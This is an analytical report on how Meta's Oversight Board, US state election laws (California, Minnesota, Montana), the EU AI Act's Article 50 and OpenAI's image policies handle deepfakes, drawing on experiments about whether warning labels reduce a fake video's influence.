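In October 2022, Joe Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter and, at her direction, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second edited video that looped the moment of contact, so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, and Meta closed the report without reviewing it. On appeal, a human reviewer left the post up.

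Meta's manipulated-media rule did not cover the clip. As the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) explains, moderators could remove a video under that rule only if it met all of these conditions:

- Someone had made or altered it with AI.
- It would probably convince an average person that the subject had said words they never said.
- An average person would not notice the alteration.

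The Board upheld Meta's decision because the Biden clip was made with ordinary editing, showed an invented act instead of invented words, and obviously looped. But the Board called the rule "incoherent". A video made with ordinary editing can mislead people as much as one made with AI, and a faked act can do as much damage as faked speech. Meta explained that when it wrote the rule, it considered videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect.

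The Board also complained that Meta had never said what harm the rule was supposed to prevent, beyond people being misled. The Board judges Meta's rules by international human rights standards, and it said that under those standards preventing deception is not in itself a sufficient reason to restrict speech. Meta had to name a further harm, such as interference with the right to vote. The Board said that if a video broke no other rule, Meta should label it and leave it up.

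A minority of members would have removed the clip. They argued that a false video that looks like evidence of a serious crime is defamatory and damages elections, and that no milder measure would prevent the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with the bribery video give this argument some support, since many participants relied on a confession they knew was fake. But the Biden post had fewer than 30 views, so its own effect on any election was negligible.

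The Board did not discuss how the clip affected the granddaughter. She had not agreed to appear in a sexualised fake either, and unlike her grandfather, she did not hold public office.

### From removal to labels

In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label more AI-generated media and, from July, stop removing videos solely for breaking the manipulated-media rule. It still removes manipulated posts that break another rule, such as the one on voter interference. The present rule covers realistic images, video and audio, whatever technique someone used to make them. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes three labels:

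| Label | What it requires | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Signs that AI made or altered the content | Automatically for images with the right metadata; for video and audio, through the user's disclosure or Meta's policy team |
| High Risk | Digital alteration, and a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public on an important matter | Only through Meta's in-house policy teams |
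| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | Only through Meta's in-house policy teams |

The first label still depends on how someone made the content, while the other two depend on its likely effect on the audience. None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, but people who try to reshare a high-risk post see a pop-up notice.

Disclosure works badly against deliberate deception, because a person who wants to fool viewers has no reason to admit using AI. In the Biden decision, the Board warned that if Meta labelled only a small share of altered media, users might trust everything without a label. It also cited Meta's evidence that labels lose their effect over time. For those reasons, the Board left photographs out of its recommendation, but Meta included them.

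### Two fake nudes and the word "derogatory"

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) deals with AI-generated nude images of two women, public figures in India and the United States. Both images broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" in Meta's bullying and harassment policy. Meta had removed the American image automatically but left the Indian one on Instagram.

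Someone had posted an identical copy of the American image earlier. Meta's specialists reviewed that copy because press reports showed that the image was spreading, and they added it to a bank of digital fingerprints that the company uses to find and remove duplicates. There were no such reports about the Indian image. A user reported it for pornography, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then closed the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case. The Board worried about how relying on press reports would affect private individuals, since fake images of them rarely make the news.

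Meta told the Board that "derogatory" referred to images sexualised in ways "likely to be unwanted by the target". The Board replied that "non-consensual" would be clearer, and that "photoshop" was too narrow to cover generative AI. It also advised Meta to move the rule into its policy on adult sexual exploitation. A rule about bullying implies that the poster wants to attack someone, but people also post sexual fakes to attract followers or make money. The user who posted the American image claimed they only wanted to entertain people. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such images removed, had never heard of the "derogatory" rule and had been reporting the images under other policies.

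The Board said a label would not be enough here because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image, not only from believing it. This is consistent with the Biden ruling, which recommended labels for content whose only problem was that it was misleading.

Meta reasonably objected that moving the "derogatory" rule into the exploitation policy could make sexual fakes harder to remove. Under the "derogatory" rule, moderators assume that the person shown did not want the image, while under the exploitation policy they need some sign that consent is missing. In response, the Board advised Meta to treat evidence that AI had created or altered the sexual content as a sign of missing consent. It also advised Meta to drop, for these images, the condition that they be non-commercial or come from a private setting.

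The existing and proposed rules ask moderators for quite different things:

| Rule | What a moderator must find | What shows that consent is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Derogatory sexualized photoshop" | A real person's face combined with a nude, nearly nude or sexually posed body | Nothing further; Meta presumes the image is unwanted |
| Intimate imagery, under the exploitation policy | A nearly nude or sexual image, non-commercial and from a private setting, with a sign of missing consent | A vengeful caption or comment; police, media or survivors' representatives; a report from the person shown or someone with the same name |
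| The Board's 2024 proposal | Nude or sexual content that AI created or altered | The use of AI or other manipulation |
| The Board's 2026 proposal | Intimate AI-generated content that imitates a real person | The imitation, as indicated by captions, comments, page titles or reports |

Meta also bans adult nudity in general, regardless of consent. Since May 2024 this ban has covered all photorealistic imagery, and moderators presume that an image is photorealistic if they are unsure. Because the rule is artifact-based, they don't have to investigate consent in many of the most explicit cases. Consent matters more for images that reveal less, like many of the pictures Grok made.

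Changing the wording to "non-consensual" would not solve every problem. In 2024 Meta removed a parody film poster of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz under the "derogatory" rule, then restored it after the Board took up the case (Oversight Board, *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, 2024). Neither candidate had agreed to the poster, so a moderator looking only for consent would have removed it too. To protect satire like this, the policy would need either a narrow definition of sexual content or an exception for satire.

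### A video that fell between Meta's rules

In October 2025 Meta extended its exploitation policy to AI-generated imagery but did not accept the use of AI as a sign that consent was missing. It also kept the words "derogatory" and "photoshop" in the bullying policy. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) concerns a post that fell into the resulting gap.

An Instagram user had posted a suggestive but not explicit video of a woman, apparently generated by AI. Two people reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports. One of them told the Board that the woman was a friend who had not consented and had already closed her account.

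When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists examined the video and left it up for adults only. They considered it too mild for the "derogatory" rule. It met the exploitation policy's broader definition of near nudity, but they saw no sign that consent was missing, or even that the woman was real, because she had not reported it herself. Meta said it would have removed the video if she had, so in practice, enforcement of the consent rule for a private individual depended on who complained.

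In June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and declared AI-generated impersonation "non-consensual by default". This presumption helps only after a moderator has concluded that the video imitates a real person, and a moderator who doesn't know the woman may have no way to tell. The Board suggested looking for clues in captions, comments and page titles. If there are none and the poster has disclosed using AI, it said, a moderator may have grounds to conclude that the woman is invented. Private individuals therefore depend heavily on reports from people who recognise them.

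The Board therefore recommended letting users designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that could report intimate images on their behalf. This might not have helped the woman in the video, who no longer had an account. Some members also wanted Meta to consider reports from anyone who recognised a person without an account. The Board considered matching users' faces against uploaded content but rejected the idea because of concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias.

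### Rulings on a footballer, a war and a councillor

In June 2025 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an advertisement for a gambling app that featured a deepfake of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. The advertisement had more than 600,000 views and over 50 reports, according to The Verge Today's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*. A false endorsement uses the celebrity's likeness and may cost viewers money, so both the person depicted and the audience have a complaint. The Board said Meta's reviewers were not "empowered" to enforce the company's rule against such scams. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough* reports that a Meta spokesperson called many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate" and said the company was testing facial recognition.

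The Board continued to prefer labels to removal when the only harm was deception. In November 2025 it let Meta leave up a video in which someone had altered protest footage to falsely show support for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. About 100,000 people had seen it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. The Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* explains that Meta should have warned viewers with a label because the video could deceive them on a matter of public importance.

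The Board reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 about a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video had more than 700,000 views during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The complaint did not depend on anybody's likeness. The Board thought the video was unlikely to cause imminent violence, so it said a "High Risk AI" label would have been enough. Some members also wanted Meta to limit the video's spread.

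After the Board flagged a digitally created antisemitic image of a Jewish man with the devil, Meta removed it under its rule on hateful conduct, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026). AI played little part in the reasoning. The image could spread hatred of Jewish people even if viewers knew it wasn't a photograph.

Hate speech was also the deciding issue in a case about a Labour councillor in Scotland. In a realistic fake video, she appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed her report. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), published in September, the majority ordered Meta to remove the video because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. Without that accusation, the majority would have left the video up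 with a "High Risk AI" label. The video did not count as bullying, partly because Meta gives public figures less protection than private individuals.

The councillor got the video removed because it insulted other people. The majority's reasoning suggests that a video of her confessing to theft would have stayed up with a label. This follows from the Biden ruling but is harder to reconcile with the Board's emphasis on control over one's likeness in the sexual cases. Some members disagreed with the majority and thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees. On deception, one minority would have accepted the milder "AI Info" label. Another favoured removal, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice, which does make labelling a weak alternative.

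On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an altered interview that showed a women's health campaigner giving health advice she had never given. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) records the company's view that its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults did not cover invented conduct. The Board had criticised a similar distinction in the Biden case, where the old rule covered false words but not false acts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two September cases and gave Meta 60 days to respond.

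The Oversight Board has not yet decided how much leeway to give satire. Meta had declined to label an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls because it considered the video comic and unlikely to deceive the public. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued that Meta's threshold for labels was too high and that satire should not be exempt. But the user deleted the post, and the Board announced in May that the case was over (*Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

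### Can reviewers judge consent and deception at scale?

Meta's moderators handle too many posts to investigate each one, so critics of the Board's approach can say that reviewers will have to guess about consent and the effect on viewers. Meta also objects that it cannot verify reports from third parties, who might make false claims about images that consenting adults had shared.

The Board accepted part of this argument in 2024. It considered having Meta presume that all intimate imagery was nonconsensual, but concluded that this would remove too much permitted content and would not work with Meta's automated tools. It proposed the presumption only for AI-generated images, and acknowledged that Meta would occasionally remove something the person shown had agreed to. Meta can hardly call this presumption unworkable, because it already makes the same one under the "derogatory" rule. The objection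 is stronger for suggestive videos of unknown women, because a moderator first has to determine whether the woman is real.

On deception, the Board replied that Meta's old test wasn't easy to apply either, because nobody could reliably distinguish AI-generated media from other edited media at scale. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the new test practical. Six users reported the Haifa video and an automated system sent it to outside fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it until after the Board had selected the case. Meta's policy team then reviewed it and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

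The Board wants Meta to improve its detection tools, preserve records of origin and send more posts to the teams that can apply high-risk labels. Better detection would help Meta find AI-generated videos, but someone would still have to decide which ones could seriously deceive the public. Meta could reasonably concentrate that effort on posts with large audiences. The same approach works badly for intimate images, because a fake that only twenty colleagues see may harm a woman the most.

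Nobody reviewed the reports about the Indian image or the Scottish councillor until the Board stepped in. Like many of the failures in these cases, this had little to do with difficult judgements, and more reviewers might have helped. They would not have helped with the Instagram video, which Meta's specialists examined but left up because a friend's report carried no weight under the rule. The Board chooses its cases from appeals and referrals, so they are examples of how Meta's system can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

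Fingerprint banks are one way to apply careful judgement at scale, since a specialist can review an image once and Meta can then remove every copy it finds. The banks are less useful against generative AI, which can produce a new image for every post.

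## Election deepfakes: laws against misleading the viewer

After the Oversight Board's ruling on the Biden clip, Meta stopped removing videos just because they mislead people. Several American states, by contrast, have made it unlawful to share some misleading fakes around an election. These laws place the harm in the audience. A voter watches a fake video of a candidate saying something she never said, believes it, and votes differently or stays at home.

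If the harm is a false belief, a clear notice should prevent it, because a voter who knows that a video is synthetic has no reason to believe what it shows. Parody should be lawful as long as viewers recognize it as parody. The candidate's permission shouldn't matter, since a fake she approved can deceive voters just as well. California and Minnesota each followed this reasoning only in part, and the same video became a test of both states' laws.

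### The Harris parody and California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice says she was picked as "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody", and a notice disclosed the digital editing. Elon Musk shared the video on X without saying that it was a parody or had been edited. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his law firm, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

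The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election material. It banned media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record and it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. Candidates could post fakes of themselves and satirists could post fakes of other people, but both had to include a disclaimer in a set format. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue, even over a repost.

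The second law, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to block similar content about candidates (MediaPost, *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). Platforms would also have had to remove fakes that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops states from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) does not decide the free-speech claims of X Corp. and the video site Rumble, so it leaves open whether a state may ban deceptive fakes. It also gives little guidance on companies whose own models make the videos, because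 Section 230 protects services from liability for content that someone else provides.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez found that the law discriminated by topic, viewpoint and speaker. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that the state's interest was compelling. Deepfakes can confuse voters, and the order mentions robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that purported to come from Joe Biden and told people not to vote. But Mendez found several faults with the means.

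The viewpoint problem came from the law's focus on harm to candidates. A fake of a candidate rescuing a child from a flood misleads voters as much as a fake of her taking a bribe, yet AB 2839 punished only the second. A law aimed only at protecting voters from false beliefs would have covered both. California borrowed the concept of reputational harm from laws that protect the person depicted, but it let strangers sue over that harm.

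Mendez also thought the state had ignored milder options, such as targeting lies about when, where or how to vote, limiting lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, or paying for public education. California's expert argued that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Grok and Community Notes, the system on X through which users add corrections, were already correcting them at scale. Mendez held that California had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

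The disclaimer did not help satirists, because in many videos it would have filled the whole screen and, according to the order, requiring one "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the font-size rule, but Mendez would not uphold the disclaimer requirement on its own. Without the ban, the law would have required labels on satire but not on videos meant to deceive.

In the order, Mendez also calls the law too vague. A deepfake of a candidate promising open borders might please her supporters and alienate everyone else, so its effect on her "electoral prospects" depends on who is watching. When Mendez asked whether the Harris video broke the law, the state's lawyer did not take a position, even though Newsom had signed the law after condemning that video.

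### Why courts protect lies, and why defamation survives

The main precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. The Supreme Court struck the law down without a majority opinion. Four justices held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, and that the lies governments have traditionally been allowed to punish, such as fraud and perjury, do some further harm. They also thought that others could easily expose a lie like Alvarez's, for instance by checking a public list of medal holders.

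Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other two votes, using a less demanding test. Breyer acknowledged that lies can do more damage in politics, where they may change votes, but warned that prosecuting them is also more dangerous there, because a prosecution can do the same. California's law illustrates his concern, because the governor who signed it belonged to the same party as the candidate in the video, and the law let state officials ask a court to stop people from sharing such material.

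California argued that deceiving voters is itself the kind of further harm that *Alvarez* requires. Mendez replied that an intention to deceive is not enough. Fraud, for example, requires that somebody relied on the lie and lost something. This standard is hard for an election law to meet, because it is difficult to prove that a particular video changed a vote, and a voter who was fooled may never find out.

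Defamation law also punishes falsehoods, and courts have long accepted it. It covers a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that damages their reputation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The mayor in the fake picture with the envelope could therefore sue whoever made it if viewers could reasonably take it as fact, but the residents who believed it could not sue for defamation.

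Defamation also depends on the audience, since a picture that nobody believes usually does no damage to reputation in the legal sense. But the harm is to one person, who decides whether to sue and has to prove her case. Defamation law therefore avoids several of the problems Mendez found in AB 2839, which punished speech that was merely likely to cause harm, covered harm to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as her reputation, and let almost anyone sue.

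Defamation law is a poor way to protect an election, though. A candidate may win damages long after losing the vote, and some election fakes defame nobody. For example, a synthetic video of a ballot box on fire can keep voters at home without harming an identifiable person's reputation. The law on voting procedures that Mendez suggests would cover some of these cases. This audience-based rule would apply only to facts that officials can check without judging anyone's politics.

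### Minnesota: when a title makes a fake lawful

Minnesota's law carries criminal penalties and has so far fared better in court than California's. It defines a deepfake as material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts" speech or conduct that never happened. As passed in 2023, the law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election if the sharer knows or should know it is one, the person depicted has not consented, and the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2024 legislators extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and required candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

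Minnesota's consent condition is a poor fit for a law meant to protect voters. If a candidate approves a realistic fake of herself giving a speech in fluent Somali, Minnesota allows it, however many people it fools. California would have required her to add a disclaimer. But Minnesota's law avoids one of the problems with California's, because it covers fakes intended to influence the result, whether they are flattering or damaging.

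Kohls challenged the Minnesota law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. Colloton (2026), writing in February for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, held that Kohls had no standing to sue because his videos carried a parody label, so no reasonable person would take them as fact and the law did not cover them. Franson had standing because her post had no label, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had found the video realistic. But the court refused to block the law while the case proceeded, because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction and had voted for the law herself. It did not rule on whether the law is constitutional.

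Kohls's video was lawful in Minnesota because its informal label took it outside the definition of a deepfake. According to Mendez, the same video was unlawful in California, where satirists had to use the official disclaimer and Kohls had not.

Kohls's lawyers objected to winning because of a label. In a petition for rehearing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) pointed out that the word "parody" was in the title, not the video, while the statute's test is how realistic the video is. It is similarly unclear whether captions count under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires courts to consider the depiction as a whole. The Eighth Circuit's reading suits a law about false beliefs, because viewers read titles. But it also means that a lawful video can become a criminal one when somebody reposts it without its title, which is roughly what happened to Franson. A generator that puts a notice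 in the picture or soundtrack reduces that risk, although people can still crop or cut the notice out.

The state also lost some of its evidence that open debate cannot cope with deepfakes. One of its experts, Jeff Hancock, made that argument in a declaration that cited an article invented by ChatGPT. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that the district court excluded the whole declaration.

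X Corp. has also sued Minnesota over its deepfake law. In 2025 the district court paused the company's constitutional claims because of Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim continue (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December the judge found that X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). According to FindLaw, she thought users might face charges under the law but the platform itself was unlikely to. X then amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked her to dismiss the amended version as well (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

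A third state, Montana, lost a constitutional case in September 2026, when federal judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new election deepfake law, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

| Law and challenger | Result so far | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee, and a third plaintiff) | Unconstitutional | California's officials may not enforce it against the three plaintiffs |
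| California AB 2655 (X Corp., Rumble and others) | Conflicts with Section 230 | On appeal to the Ninth Circuit |
| Minnesota (Kohls and Franson) | No temporary block; constitutionality undecided | The Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing; the case is on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s |
| Minnesota (X Corp.) | No standing on the original complaint | Minnesota seeks dismissal of the amended complaint |
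| Montana (a political action committee) | Violates the First Amendment | The committee won in the district court in September 2026 |

California appealed in September 2025, but Kohls's lawyers describe the 2026 briefs as concerning only AB 2655. X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026), counts eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. The last filing the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists is from 11 March, and there was no public sign of a Ninth Circuit decision by early December. Meanwhile, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court overturns the judgment.

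The AB 2839 injunction names three plaintiffs and binds state officials, so it is narrower than headlines about a "struck down" law suggest. The law also lets private viewers sue, and they could still sue someone other than the plaintiffs who posts a fake. Mendez's reasoning would give that person a strong defence, but other courts do not have to follow it.

### Article 50: a duty to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes instead of banning them. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system to create a deepfake must clearly disclose that the content is artificial by the time the viewer first encounters it. The duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the one in this report's other cases because it includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events, such as a synthetic video of a burning ballot box.

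The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that the EU agreed in May gave providers of some existing systems more time to meet a separate requirement to mark their output in a form that software can detect, but did not postpone the disclosure duty.

Article 50 has a lighter disclosure rule for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker must still disclose that the work contains generated material, but may do so in a way that does not spoil it. A line in the credits or description might be enough. This is close to the rule that an audience-based theory would support. It also avoids two of the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839, because it covers flattering as well as damaging fakes and does not require a notice that fills the screen. Kohls's title and notice would probably have satisfied Article 50.

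People could still disagree about what "evidently" means. The script of the Harris video is absurd enough to show that it is a joke, but a governor and a senator worried that it would mislead people. A drier satire could fool many more, and its maker would then have to make the full disclosure. Reposts are a bigger weakness, because the duty falls on the person who used the AI system. Someone in Musk's position, who only shares the finished video, is probably outside it. Minnesota's offence does cover sharing.

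An American labeling requirement would face legal trouble even without a ban. Mendez held that a law requiring disclosure in non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, and that a burdensome notice requirement fails even if the notice is true. The EU can require labels more easily, but the value of its rule depends on whether labels work.

### Do people discount a video they know is fake?

Most research on deepfakes has examined whether people can spot them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites work in which people did no better than chance and overestimated their ability. A label should make spotting deepfakes unnecessary, so the effect of a disclosure law depends on whether people who accept the label then disregard the video.

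Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with a total of 673 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants watched a fake or authentic confession, and some groups received a warning first. They then rated the speaker's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say". The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

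| Experiment | Guilt rating after a fake with a specific warning | Comparison group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribery, 175 Americans | 0.87 | −0.40, incriminating words covered by noise | 0.96 |
| 2: bribery, 275 Americans | 0.62 | −0.29, incriminating words covered by noise | 0.60 |
| 3: vegan influencer admits eating meat, 223 Britons | 1.04 | 2.00, authentic video without a warning | 0.53 |

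In the first two experiments, the effect size measures the influence that remained after the warning, but in the third it measures how much less a fake confession with a warning influenced viewers than an authentic one. The third experiment had no group that didn't see the confession, so its evidence of lasting influence is that the rating stayed above zero. Half of the 30 people who accepted that the influencer's video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten the burger.

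In the first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked a question that bears directly on elections, whether the official was fit for public office. They used the same scale, reversed so that higher scores mean less suitable. People who saw the flagged fake gave him 1.45 and people who did not see the confession gave him 0.13, a difference of about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.02). Everyone who saw the fake also saw the warning, so the result cannot show how much the warning helped.

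The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment. The 95% confidence interval for that experiment's main effect runs from 0.14 to 1.05, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The figures for people who accepted the label also call for caution, because those people selected themselves and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The warning identified the video as a deepfake but did not state that the official was innocent. A guilty man can appear in a fake, so strictly, viewers should have answered "impossible to say", but some may have assumed that the accusation had some basis. A notice reading "he never said this, and there is no evidence that he took money" might have worked better. Real voters also know a candidate's party and record, which could make a fake less persuasive or, for people who already dislike her, more persuasive.

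*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a different way to strengthen the warning. Participants watched a deepfake of an alleged witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving them extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective. The accused person never appears in the video, so a rule about likeness would not protect them.

Evidence about real politicians suggests the damage may be brief. In the study that PsyPost describes, media literacy warnings helped the politicians' reputations no more than fact-checks did, but viewers' negative feelings had largely faded within a week. That was an isolated experiment, and a campaign may show people the same fake every day. If the finding holds, though, a fake matters most in the last days before people vote. A ban covering only those days would restrict much less speech than Minnesota's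 90-day ban, although early voting makes "the last days" hard to define.

### What labels do to authentic footage

A label can also make people doubt real recordings. In the second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky gave some people only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder did not make them more likely to say that the video was fake, but it lowered their belief in the official's guilt, from 2.14 to 0.73 after the deepfake (*d* = 0.95) and from 2.18 to 1.49 after the authentic confession (*d* = 0.60). Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings.

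The false warning made people less ready to rely on the authentic bribery footage, but in the influencer experiment it had no statistically significant effect on how guilty people thought the influencer was or how fake they thought the video was. Of the participants who saw the warning, 79% still relied on the authentic video, compared with 83% of those who saw no warning. The difference between the two experiments may be due to chance or may reflect how people used the warnings, since most of those who recognized a flagged fake cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, rather than the warning.

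An earlier study, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), shows how a vague warning can leave viewers doubting authentic videos. Participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% identified only the deepfake, and the rest labelled at least one authentic video as fake. Such doubt helps politicians who want to dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend".

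These results favour Article 50's approach over general public warnings, because its notice is tied to a particular file and comes from someone who knows how the file was made. Labels from platforms and outside checkers, including the fact-checks and user notes that Mendez prefers, carry more risk because the people applying them have to guess how it was made.

### If a labelled fake still works

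Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labelling is not sufficient and that governments should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. An American state could use their results to answer Mendez, who found no substantial evidence that milder measures would fail. But the results show that warnings fail only in part. In the second experiment, a specific warning cut the share of people who relied on the fake by almost half, so a judge could fairly ask the state to try better labels first. Experimental evidence also cannot fix a law that is vague or discriminates by viewpoint.

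A harder problem is that a labeled fake may still influence viewers without giving them a false belief. Some viewers who know that a video is fake still wrongly conclude that the official took a bribe, and an election law could address that mistake. Others may only think less of him. Caricature has always had that effect, and *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* protects it. A law against any fake that still influences people despite a label would apply most clearly to the most effective satire.

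So the argument for going beyond labels is stronger when it rests on harm to the person depicted, who is harmed whatever viewers believe about the video's origin. Defamation law gives that person little help against a clearly labelled fake. The Eighth Circuit drew on defamation law when it held that a parody label shows viewers not to take a video as fact, and the same label would probably defeat a candidate's lawsuit. A right in one's likeness, like the one Denmark proposed, could protect the person depicted, but it would need an exception for satire, and the same argument about the Harris video would then arise.

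Companies that write rules for image generators also have to decide whether their rules on fakes of politicians should protect voters or the politicians themselves. To protect voters, a company can allow a fake with a good label, and it should test what people believe after watching, since a watermark proves very little about that. A label is not enough to protect the politician, so under that aim the model should refuse to make realistic scenes of bribery even when the user promises to mark them as fake.

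## OpenAI's image and video rules from DALL·E 2 to Sora 2

In 2022, OpenAI banned all pictures of politicians in DALL·E 2, which generated images from short written descriptions. Because the ban covered every such picture, OpenAI didn't have to decide whether it was protecting voters or the politicians. In March 2025, it began letting ChatGPT draw public figures unless they objected. Six months later, OpenAI required living people's permission before users could depict them in its video app, Sora 2, but let anyone depict the dead.

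### DALL·E 2: pictures fit for all ages

OpenAI told DALL·E 2's first users not to create, upload or share images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm". G is the American film rating for general audiences, including small children. The policy went on to list eleven kinds of barred content, which rendo1 and luc's *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (2022), a manual by two fans, reproduces. The policy's wording suggests where each harm was supposed to lie, though some categories could go in more than one place:

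| Category | Where the harm seems to lie | A legitimate request that the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Audience, and the group under attack | A Nazi rally for a history lesson |
| Harassment | Depicted person | A teasing caricature for a friend's retirement card |
| Violence | Artifact | A battle scene for a novel |
| Self-harm | Audience, who might imitate it | A poster about recovering from an eating disorder |
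| Sexual | Artifact | A nude in the style of a Renaissance painting |
| Shocking | Audience, who might be disgusted | A cartoon of a sneeze |
| Illegal activity | Artifact, or an audience who might imitate it | A burglar for the cover of a crime story |
| Deception | Audience | An illustration for an article about a current war |
| Political | Audience | A ballot box on a poster urging people to vote |
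| Public and personal health | Audience | A diagram showing how to use an inhaler |
| Spam | Audience, as unwilling recipients | Few, since the rule is about bulk sending |

Most of these categories seem to exist because of how a picture might affect viewers, but OpenAI defined them by subject. For example, it presumably worried about false medical advice, yet the health rule covered correct diagrams as well as dangerous ones. A list of subjects is much easier to enforce, because a filter can recognise a ballot box more easily than it can check whether a poster gives the right polling date.

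Only the harassment rule was mainly about a particular person. Separate terms also barred users from uploading pictures of people to alter them, and OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes filters that rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to draw public figures. OpenAI said the filters were meant to prevent deception. They also protected the people in the rejected photographs, but as a side effect of protecting viewers.

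OpenAI at first blocked DALL·E 2 from producing realistic faces. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, OpenAI lifted that restriction for invented people once it thought it could reliably block public figures. The change removed most of the risk to real people but left some risk to viewers, since a swindler can still use an invented face in a false dating profile.

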